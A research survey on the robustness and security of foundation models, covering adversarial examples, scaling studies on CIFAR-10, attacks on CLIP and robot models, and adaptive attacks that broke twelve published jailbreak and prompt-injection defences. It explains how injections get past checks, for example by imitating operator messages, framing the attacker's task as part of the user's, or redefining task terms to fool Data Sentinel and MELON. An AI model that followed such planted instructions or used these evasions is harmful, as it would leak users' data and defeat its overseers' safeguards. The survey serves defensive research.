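# Open problems in the robustness, verification and security of foundation models

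## What do robustness, verification and security mean for a foundation model?

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, much of it from the internet, that many people other than its developer use for their own purposes. The best-known kind is the language model, but there are others, such as image-text models, which handle pictures and words together. The same model may answer customers' questions in one product and write software in another, so a weakness in it can affect every product that relies on it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people exploit such weaknesses and what developers can do about it.

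Researchers in this field have three different goals. *Robustness* means that the model behaves correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model and counting the failures, so the evidence covers only attacks that someone has tried. *Verification* means proving that the model meets a specification, which is an exact statement of a property it should have. The proof may be exact or have a stated probability of error, but it must cover every input that the specification covers. *Security* means that the whole system, including the model and the software, data and accounts around it, resists an attacker with stated powers.

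Robustness, verification and security are separate aims, and achieving one does not guarantee the others. A bank can run its chatbot on a model that any determined user can prompt into misbehaving and still keep its customers' money safe, provided that the software gives the model no access to accounts. A proof that no slight alteration of a photograph changes a model's answer does not protect against an intruder who replaces the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

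Of the three, verification by proof is the rarest. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) contrast machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions. Nobody has such proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can show at any time that they don't.

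### Average case and worst case

A model can be reliable without being robust. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed this with images of handwritten digits. When some images were covered in random noise so heavy that a person can hardly read the digits, the model still labeled 51% of them correctly. Other images were given distortions calculated to mislead the model being tested. These distortions were about a sixteenth as large as the random noise, but the model got every one of these images wrong.

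Average-case performance is how well a model does on inputs as they happen to arrive, including those with random noise. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the most damaging input the attacker can produce. Szegedy and colleagues described these damaging inputs as pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits, so ordinary testing tends to miss them.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test cases in which it reaches its goal. If an attack works on 1% of attempts and attempts are independent, an attacker who gets 100 attempts per test case will succeed at least once in about 63% of test cases (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Neither rate means much unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

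### What the attacker wants, knows, may change and can spend

No system resists every conceivable attacker, so a claim of security needs a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and of what the attacker can change. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field's first decade, sort the attacker's goals into categories long used in computer security. An attack on integrity makes the system do the wrong thing, an attack on availability stops legitimate users from using it, and an attack on privacy extracts information. For models that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker wants the system to produce something its owner has tried to block.

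As for knowledge, an attacker with white-box access sees the weights and can calculate how any small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access by whether the attacker also gets the model's numerical scores for each possible next piece of text or only the finished answer. Many grey-box cases fall in between white-box and black-box access, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its weights.

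Hiding a model's weights gives only limited protection against attack. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of the altered images they had made to fool one network also fooled networks trained separately on different data. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one of the many open-weight models that anyone can download, then try it on a model whose weights are hidden. Researchers test defences with white-box access even where real attackers would lack it, both because attacks can transfer in this way and because they want to know the worst case.

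The attacker's computing budget is more contentious. Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker a lot of computation because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure in the way a good cipher does. That seems the right standard for designing a defence, but a company deciding what to release will also want to know what an attack costs, since many attackers will not pay for the cluster.

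### One email assistant, four attacks

The most useful way to sort attacks on foundation models is by what the attacker can change. Vassilev and colleagues list four things an attacker may control: the queries sent to the model, documents it reads while working, its training data, and the model itself. An assistant built on a language model might, for example, read a user's inbox, summarise it, draft replies and send them.

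| Attack | What the attacker controls | What happens | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user's own request | The user gets the assistant to write a fraudulent message in a bank's name, which its developer trained it to refuse | The people who receive the message |
| Prompt injection | One email in the inbox | A stranger's email contains instructions; the assistant follows them while summarising and forwards private mail to the stranger | The user |
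| Data poisoning | Some of the training data | Someone plants text that the developer later collects; the finished assistant misreports any email that mentions a certain company | Users who rely on those summaries |
| Weight tampering | The weights | Someone downloads the model, retrains it until it no longer refuses, and runs the copy to write fraudulent mail | The people who receive the mail |

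A jailbreak may use similar wording to a prompt injection, but the attacker is the user rather than a third party. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to a decades-old flaw in databases, where an attacker types commands into a field meant for data. They also describe how such an attack could spread by itself, through a planted email containing instructions for the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book.

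An attacker who poisons the training data acts before the assistant exists and need never interact with it afterwards. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. To use one, the attacker must also control whatever later carries the trigger, as well as the training data.

An attacker who has a model's weights has the most power. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that older research on images never had to consider this attacker, because anyone allowed to retrain an image classifier could trivially make it inaccurate. The threat is serious for a language model because the attacker wants dangerous information or assistance and does not mind if retraining damages the model in other respects.

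Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, instead sort attacks by the direction of influence between data and models. Poisoning, harmful retraining and jailbreaks then fall into one class because in each, data acts on a model. This shows what the attacks have in common mathematically, but it also groups attackers who type into a chat window with attackers who hold the weights, and no single defence works the same way against both.

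### From spam filters to a formal problem

The field began with email too. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could get past simple filters by changing a few words, for instance by misspelling suspicious ones and adding innocent ones. For some years researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would resist such attacks. Biggio and Roli recount a 2013 case in which Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files and got only 0.025% of those files past it. Šrndić and Laskov credited the detector's nonlinear design, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues built an attack that followed the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the input most changes the output), and it evaded nonlinear detectors as well.

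Szegedy and colleagues reached much the same method that year from a different starting point. While studying what image networks had learned, they found that almost invisible changes to an image could change a network's answer. They had expected this to take a visible change to the object or its background. They named the altered images adversarial examples, a term that now covers any input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that these errors occur because the networks are nearly linear, and used this explanation to derive a quick way of making such images.

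Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem the form in which most researchers still state it. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and θ the model's weights. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which must come from an allowed set *S*. In the classic version no pixel may change by more than 8/255:

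$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255\}$$

A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value in the picture at once, but none by more than eight steps. Training a robust model then means solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where *D* is the distribution from which the images and labels come. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimum is the developer's: choose weights for which even that change does little harm on average over the images.

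Adversarial training follows the formula directly. For each batch of training images the developer searches for damaging perturbations, updates the weights so that the model does better on the altered images, and repeats. The quick method of 2014 takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, giving *x* + ε·sgn(∇ₓ*L*). Mądry and colleagues took many smaller steps of size α, returning to the allowed region after each one:

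$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here Π stands for moving to the nearest point that the rules permit.

If the inner maximum for an image is small enough that the label cannot change, no allowed attack on that image can succeed. Following gradients finds a high loss, but not necessarily the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the losses they reached were close together, with no outliers. They took this as good evidence that gradient methods would find nothing much worse, but granted that isolated worse points might exist. Verifying that a model is robust therefore requires proving an upper bound on the loss, because an attack gives only a lower bound.

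In results that are now out of date, their best models of 2017 correctly labelled more than 89% of handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set.

### Searching for attacks on language models

Language models have no well-defined set *S*, because the attacker may write anything, at any length. Rando and colleagues stress that nobody has a formula for "harmful" to replace *L* either. They are not persuaded by some researchers' argument that the new problem should be easier because a language model need only avoid producing certain material, while a classifier must give the right answer for each picture. The same knowledge can take countless forms, and a user can split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts.

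Attackers and testers search this space in four main ways.

- **By gradients.** With white-box access one can calculate which changes to the input would make a chosen answer more likely, and then look for words that approximate those changes. A word does not change by small amounts as a pixel does, so the search is slow and unreliable. By the count that Nasr and colleagues give, one well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, 256,000 in all, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words).
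- **By trial and error.** A program keeps a pool of candidate texts, alters or recombines them, and retains whichever come closest to the goal. It needs no gradients, only some way of scoring the model's responses.
- **By another language model.** One model writes candidate attacks, the target responds, and a judge, often a third model, scores the result. The attacker can also use the scores to train the first model, so that its attempts improve.
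- **By people.** Testers invent pretexts, play roles and steer long conversations, and they adjust when something fails. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario set for them.

A short program is better than any human at attacking image classifiers. Rando and colleagues report that humans are better at attacking language models, though the comparison they cite dates from 2024 and automated attackers have improved since. Attacks on language models are also harder to score, because deciding whether a response is harmful takes more judgement than checking whether an image label is correct. Many automated judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is useless. Two published attack success rates may therefore differ because the judges differed.

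Newer models seem harder to break than older ones, and Rando and colleagues accept that average-case behaviour may be improving. But they argue that worst-case robustness has barely improved, and that even the 8/255 problem, which has exact rules and a simple measure of success, remains largely unsolved.

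## Why are small changes to an image still enough to fool a model?

The colour photographs in CIFAR-10 are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each shows one of ten kinds of animal or vehicle. A network with ordinary training labels about 95% of the test photographs correctly. If an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, the same kind of network gets all of them wrong, and the best defended network gets about 74% right. Few problems in the field have such exact rules or such small inputs, yet this one is still unsolved after more than a decade of research. Whatever makes it hard is likely to affect larger models too.

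### The record on CIFAR-10

The leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Three of the attacks use the network's gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, needs only its outputs. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so people who invent a defence cannot make it look stronger by choosing a weak attack. Because a fixed suite can miss changes that fool a network, the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

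| Best network published in | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Best known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| (ordinary training, no defence) | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2018 network by Mądry and colleagues scores slightly lower under AutoAttack than under their own attacks. Accuracy under attack rose by 22 percentage points in the two years after that network, but by only 8 in the next four. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten, the highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench is 42.7%.

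### What more computation would buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They asked whether the problem remains open only because nobody has trained a big enough network on enough pictures. Adversarial training requires a ten-step attack on each picture before the network can learn from it, so a training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

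They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from image generators run at seven levels of quality. The team measured quality by FID, a score of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, where 0 means no measurable difference. Their generators ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. After more than 200 training runs, they fitted this formula to the results:

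$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E', \qquad B' = B(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

*L* is the network's loss on the test photographs, combining its performance with and without an attack. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. The fitted constants are *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, *E* = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and its training set grow, but *E*′ does not, and lower-quality pictures make it larger.

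Their best network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million pictures, of which 300 million were distinct. With an FID of 1.65, the formula gives a total loss *L* of about 0.70, made up of 0.06 for the network's limited size, 0.08 for its limited data and 0.56 for the floor. The team also found that accuracy under attack is close to 1.2575 − 0.7496*L*, or about 74% here. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The formula is for a slightly milder attack, which gives accuracy about one point higher, but the prediction is good for a network larger than any used in the fit.

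Four-fifths of that loss is the floor, which a bigger network cannot lower. The rest falls slowly, since halving the size term takes about 18 times as many parameters and halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images. With the same constants, ten times the computation would add only about two points of accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that, with perfect synthetic pictures and unlimited computation, *L* would level off at 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy just under 90%. With the generators they had, accuracy would level off at about 84%. They estimate that matching people at sorting thumbnails into ten categories would take around 10³⁰ FLOP even with unlimited perfect data, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. That is several hundred million times the computation used for their best network, and the best use of it would be a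 network with more than a trillion parameters.

The 90% figure is approximate. A second formula the team fitted has a floor of 0.52, which puts the plateau nearer 87%, and both formulas come from one family of networks tested on one set of photographs. The practical advice is better supported. The formula implied that the previous record-holder was too large for its training data, and a network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, beat it by about a point.

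The leaderboard results so far don't contradict the forecast, but they don't really test it either. In April 2026 the 73.71% network, from 2024, was still at the top of RobustBench. The runner-up adds a component to the same network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that accounts for the component lowers that to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper from June, also ranks the 2024 network first. A real test would require a network trained with perhaps ten times the computation, which should score about 76% if the forecast is right. *VanillaBench* (2026) collected the leaderboard's 98 robust networks for this problem in July, and all of them dated from 2018 to 2024. Researchers may have stopped trying because the problem is so hard, or because they moved on to language models.

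### Attacked pictures that people cannot read either

The limit of 8/255 is supposed to ensure that an attack never changes what a photograph shows. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues used the 2,629 of 10,000 test photographs on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and noted how confident they were. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

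The people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, and each did at least 21% worse on these than on the originals. If they had labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, which nobody checked, their accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46%. That figure is very close to the predicted plateau, and the claim that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels is based on it.

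A direct count gives a smaller number of invalid pictures, 727, or about 7% of the test. The team called a picture valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. In some of the invalid pictures, nobody could make out any object. In 39% of the 727, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most labellers made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

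Three colleagues are a very small sample, as the team acknowledge. The three colleagues also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, so some of their errors on the attacked versions probably came from the photographs being tiny and unclear rather than from the attack. The near-perfect match between people and the plateau may be partly luck, because the plateau was estimated by extending a curve far beyond the data, and the people were tested on pictures designed to fool one particular network.

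Still, the finding that some of these pictures are unreadable seems solid, and it matters for training because the milder attacks used in adversarial training can also spoil a picture. In one of the team's examples, a horse ended up looking like a mix of horse and dog, and the network would have had to learn to call it a horse. Training on such pictures could account for part of the floor in the formula. But spoiled pictures cannot be the main reason networks fail, since people could still read 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures that fooled the best network.

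### Why adversarial examples exist

One explanation for those failures is a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem with two classes, each a round cloud of points in *d* dimensions. They set the spread of the clouds so that a single example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. Learning one that also withstands an attack that can shift every coordinate by up to a fixed amount takes about √*d* times as many examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so √*d* would be about 55. The result holds for every learning algorithm.

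The theory describes round clouds of data rather than real photographs, but networks trained on photographs in 2018 also behaved as if they were short of data. Schmidt and colleagues trained one that fitted nearly all its training photographs even under attack, yet it got only 47% of the attacked test photographs right. More data has since helped, as it should if data were the bottleneck. The records of 2023 and 2024 relied on 50 million and 300 million synthetic pictures. The theory also explains why results on handwritten digits are much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when each value in the data is nearly black or white, rounding the values first removes the need for extra examples. However, the theory doesn't explain why, in the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, even an infinite supply of perfect pictures leaves about one in ten wrong.

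*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation that would hold even with unlimited training data. Suppose that a label is +1 or −1 and that one strong clue, also +1 or −1, agrees with it 95% of the time. There are also thousands of weak clues, each a random number whose mean is shifted very slightly towards the label. Each weak clue is almost useless alone, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak clues.

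Averaging 3,072 weak clues gives 99% accuracy if each leans toward the correct label by 0.054. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.108 can make them all lean toward the wrong label, so the average is wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong clue, whose two values are 2 apart. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this setting, a classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19δ of attacked ones, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

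Early evidence strongly suggested that this conflict exists in real photographs. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones could be fooled with less distortion. But those networks had not been trained to resist attack. Among networks that have been, both kinds of accuracy have risen together since 2018, as the table of records above shows. The 2024 network is only about one point less accurate on unaltered photographs than the undefended network on the leaderboard, and about six points less accurate than the best undefended ones. These comparisons mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in design, a problem that *VanillaBench* also points out. Even so, the loss of accuracy now looks modest on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only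 the combination of near-perfect accuracy and robustness.

The evidence supports the idea of strong and weak clues better than the idea of a steep trade-off. If a robust network relies on features that people also use, an attacker has to change those features to fool it, and the changed image should sometimes fool people too. The clear pictures of the wrong animal in the human study fit this prediction.

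### Smoothness and the number of parameters

A different theory blames the size of the network. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input, so a small constant means a smooth function, one whose answer cannot jump when the picture barely changes. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with *p* parameters that closely fits *n* training examples of dimension *d* must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

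$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the function fits. The argument runs as follows. Take one function with Lipschitz constant *L*, chosen before anyone has seen the data. In high dimensions a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that it matches *n* noisy labels is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A family with *p* adjustable parameters contains roughly exp(*p*) functions that differ in any way that matters. For one of them to match the labels, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*², and rearranging this gives the bound.

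CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs (*n*) with 3,072 values each (*d*), so *nd* is about 1.5 × 10⁸. A network with one parameter per photograph would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55 to fit the labels. That minimum falls to about 5 with 6 million parameters, 1 with 154 million, and 0.65 with 366 million, the size of the record-holder. A network of that size has enough parameters to fit the original photographs smoothly, but attacks still fool the record-holder on 26% of the test images.

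This calculation is rough. Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant dimension to be well below the number of pixels, because real photographs vary in far fewer ways than random images, and this would weaken the bound further. Counting the 300 million synthetic pictures instead of the 50,000 originals would raise the bound back to about 50. But the bound applies only to a network that fits its training labels more closely than the noise in them should allow, and a network trained on most pictures only once or twice may not fit them that closely.

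Even a perfectly smooth network can be wrong, since a function that gives the same answer to every picture has a Lipschitz constant of zero. If a smooth network mistakes a new photograph of a cat for a dog, it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered copy. The law is about fitting the training examples, while robustness in use depends on pictures outside the training set. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem".

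More, Das and colleagues (2026) begin to address this question in *Does Order Matter*. Suppose a function fits its noisy training labels perfectly and an attacker can move an input by a distance ρ. The function's squared error on attacked training examples is then at most (*L*ρ)², where *L* is its Lipschitz constant. This bound is close to zero if the function is smooth, meaning that *L* is small. On new examples, however, the error cannot fall below the noise in the labels. A smooth function can therefore look almost perfectly robust on its training data and still do badly on new data.

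The law also assumes isoperimetry, a condition that makes smooth functions nearly constant in high dimensions. Nobody knows how well photographs satisfy it. Without it, on the order of *n* parameters may be enough, instead of *nd*, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). The general lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which More and colleagues also arrive at, grows only as *n*^(1/*d*). For CIFAR-10, *n*^(1/*d*) is 1.004, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

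Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust networks for ImageNet might need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, about a hundred times more than anyone was using, though they called this highly speculative. Results on CIFAR-10 cast some doubt on it, since networks there have passed the threshold and gained only a few points. Of the theories here, the shortage of data has best predicted what would help, but none of them predicts the floor.

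### Pictures as a way into larger models

Foundation models, including the image-text model CLIP, have the same weakness. CLIP has one network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and another that does the same for text. Training brings the embeddings of a picture and its caption close together. A user can then sort pictures into new categories, without further training, by finding the description whose embedding is nearest to each picture's. Many later models use CLIP's image network to take in pictures. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness in Both Domains* that an attack that shifts CLIP's embeddings can therefore also damage image generators and language models built on it.

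Retraining CLIP from scratch with attacks would be very expensive, so researchers apply adversarial training to the finished model. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) traces this approach to TeCoA, which trains the image network to keep an attacked image close to the text embedding of its correct category. Researchers then test whether the protection carries over to image datasets not used in this training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended the idea to the text network, which earlier work had left undefended. Their version was much more accurate on attacked text and kept the performance of the robust image networks they paired it with.

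Training a model on attacks may not protect it against anything beyond those attacks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on naturally difficult images, with tasks that included labelling, outlining objects and answering questions. A robust version of CLIP did worse than the ordinary one in most cases. A developer who expects unusual photographs more often than deliberate attacks might be better off without the defence.

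Images are in one respect more convenient than text for attacking a language model, because colour values, unlike words, can change in small steps. The gradient methods developed for image classifiers therefore work here too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bailey and colleagues on "image hijacks", which are images that control a model's behaviour at run time.

One possible defence is to replace CLIP's image network with one trained adversarially from the start. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether such networks are suitable by fitting a linear map from their output to CLIP's embeddings. The largest ones kept much of CLIP's ability to recognise new categories. Medium-sized ones are harder to use because they were trained only on labelled photographs, not on pictures paired with text. But even a perfect image network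 would not stop someone from writing an instruction in the picture in plain letters, which the network would read correctly and the language model might follow.

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into movements. An attacker usually cannot change the pixels directly but can put something in front of the camera. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed printed patches that push the model's internal representation of a scene away from the normal one and away from the matching words. They did not need to know the model's architecture or the type of robot arm. In LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, the patches made leading models fail far more often, though a defence the team proposed undid much of the damage.

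Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a sphere with a calculated surface pattern in view of two robot models, Pi0 and RDT. The models' average success rates fell by 31.2% to 39.9%, and dropped almost to zero in complex scenes. The team tested the sphere both in simulation and on real robots. An attacker could also want to do more than make a task fail. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deals with attacks that redirect a robot's movements, and its related work includes attacks that make a robot freeze.

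A patterned ball on a table is visible to anyone, so it is not a small change in the sense of 8/255, a limit on how much each pixel can change. But it doesn't affect what the robot should do, since the cup is still a cup and the right movement is the same. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, some failures occur because the rules let an attacker change an image of a horse into one of a dog.

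## How can researchers tell whether a defence works?

Meta-SecAlign is a language model trained to ignore instructions planted in the documents it reads. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks on the model's 8-billion-parameter version, using 13 sets of tasks such as answering questions about a retrieved page.

| How the attacker chose the planted text | Success per attempt |
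|---|---|
| One fixed, plainly worded instruction | 4% |
| Several fixed templates combined | 7% |
| A language model revising its attempts (three methods) | 11% to 21% |
| An attacker model trained by standard reinforcement learning | 5% |
| An attacker model trained by an earlier specialised method, RL-Hammer | 48% |
| An attacker model trained by PISmith | 87% |

An attacker trained with standard reinforcement learning succeeded 5% of the time against the defended model. A researcher who stopped there would have reported that rate, and the test would have looked thorough. But a failed attack shows only that one search for a weakness failed, and this one failed because of how the attacker learned. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever has worked. Almost nothing worked at first, so the attacker kept producing near-copies of a few lucky attempts. Yin and colleagues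 fixed this by rewarding variety while successes were rare and by giving each success more weight. Training the attacker on more varied tasks then raised its success rate to 99% against the same defended model.

An attacker model that fails at every attempt learns nothing. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) deals with this by training the attacker on easy targets before hard ones. In September 2026, attackers trained this way could still beat leading models and the best available defences.

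### Harder to define, to solve and to evaluate

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rando and colleagues use case studies to argue that language models have made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Unlearning has become harder to define. It used to mean making a model indistinguishable from one trained without a particular example. That goal is exact, and some methods achieve it. With language models, developers want to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping biology and virology. Nobody can list all the training examples that contain the subject or say exactly where it ends.

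Prompt injection often has a clear test of success, such as whether the assistant sent an email the attacker requested, but finding the strongest attack is hard. The planted text may have to influence the model over several steps, and researchers often can't see what the model produced along the way, so they struggle to tell what to improve. People therefore still write many attacks by hand, and developers mostly train their models against attacks they already know.

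Membership inference, the task of determining whether a given text was in a model's training data, shows why evaluation is difficult. A fair test needs texts from the training data and similar texts from outside it. Researchers working with small image classifiers could hold some images back at random. Developers of language models rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to collect "unseen" texts afterwards. Those texts may differ from the training texts in other ways, such as their date, and a method that detects only those differences will seem to work.

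Researchers need a way to tell whether a defence passed a test because the defence is strong or because the test is weak. This is true even if the field looks worse only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones, a possibility that Rando and colleagues discuss.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Weak tests have often made defences look more effective than they were. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

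The team used four kinds of search, each of which proposes an attack, scores the result, keeps what looks promising and tries again. They chose the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence, so no defence faced all four.

- **Gradients.** The team used this method against only one defence, because they consider it unreliable for text.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model had five tries per session, with feedback after each, and 32 sessions per test case. Training then made its better attempts more likely.
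- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of earlier attempts and another model scored them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- **People.** The contest with over 500 participants offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges.

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an assistant handles things like email, calendars and travel bookings. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with each add-on defence. The fixed attack is a standard template supplied with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is the evolutionary search.

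| Defence | User tasks completed (no attack) | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. They also beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case tested.

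### Spotlighting, from 1% to 99%

Spotlighting is a defence that uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text and instructs the model to pay attention to the trusted part. In one AgentDojo test, a fixed attack succeeded against it only 1% of the time, but an adaptive search for attacks raised the success rate to 99%.

Spotlighting was only partly responsible for the 1% success rate, because the model tested, the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, had already been trained against injections. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded 5% of the time and the adaptive search 96%. Spotlighting therefore seemed to stop four-fifths of the fixed attacks that still got through, but it made no useful difference against the adaptive search. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed no more than about 14 queries.

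GPT-5 Mini was an exception. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without Spotlighting. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time without the defence and 47% with it, so Spotlighting may have helped here. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger search budget would break this model too, but they did not show it.

### What the defences assumed

Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and Spotlighting both assume that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. Many successful attacks instead presented the attacker's task as a step towards completing the user's, which emphasising the user's task does not prevent. RPO, a jailbreak defence, extends the prompt with wording that its developers had optimised against known attacks, but new attacks got past it.

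Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign rely on training. Their developers expected a model trained on a variety of attacks to resist others too, but the adaptive attackers succeeded with approaches the training had not covered, often imitating messages from the system's operator. Researchers had seen the same problem with image models, where adversarial training helped only if the developer kept computing new attacks as the model learned.

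Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate models that screen for malicious text. They rely on that text being recognisable, but many successful injections read like routine office notices. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block real notices. PIGuard resisted injections best, but it cut the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

Data Sentinel and MELON each depend on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the document. If the model fails, the document presumably contains instructions. The attacks that got past this check redefined the terms of the user's task instead of openly giving a new one. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the assistant repeats any action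 from the first run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it.

The attack on Data Sentinel also shows that ending a test too soon can make a broken defence appear to work. The attacker model scored badly for the first part of its training, then found a few attacks that partly worked and improved quickly.

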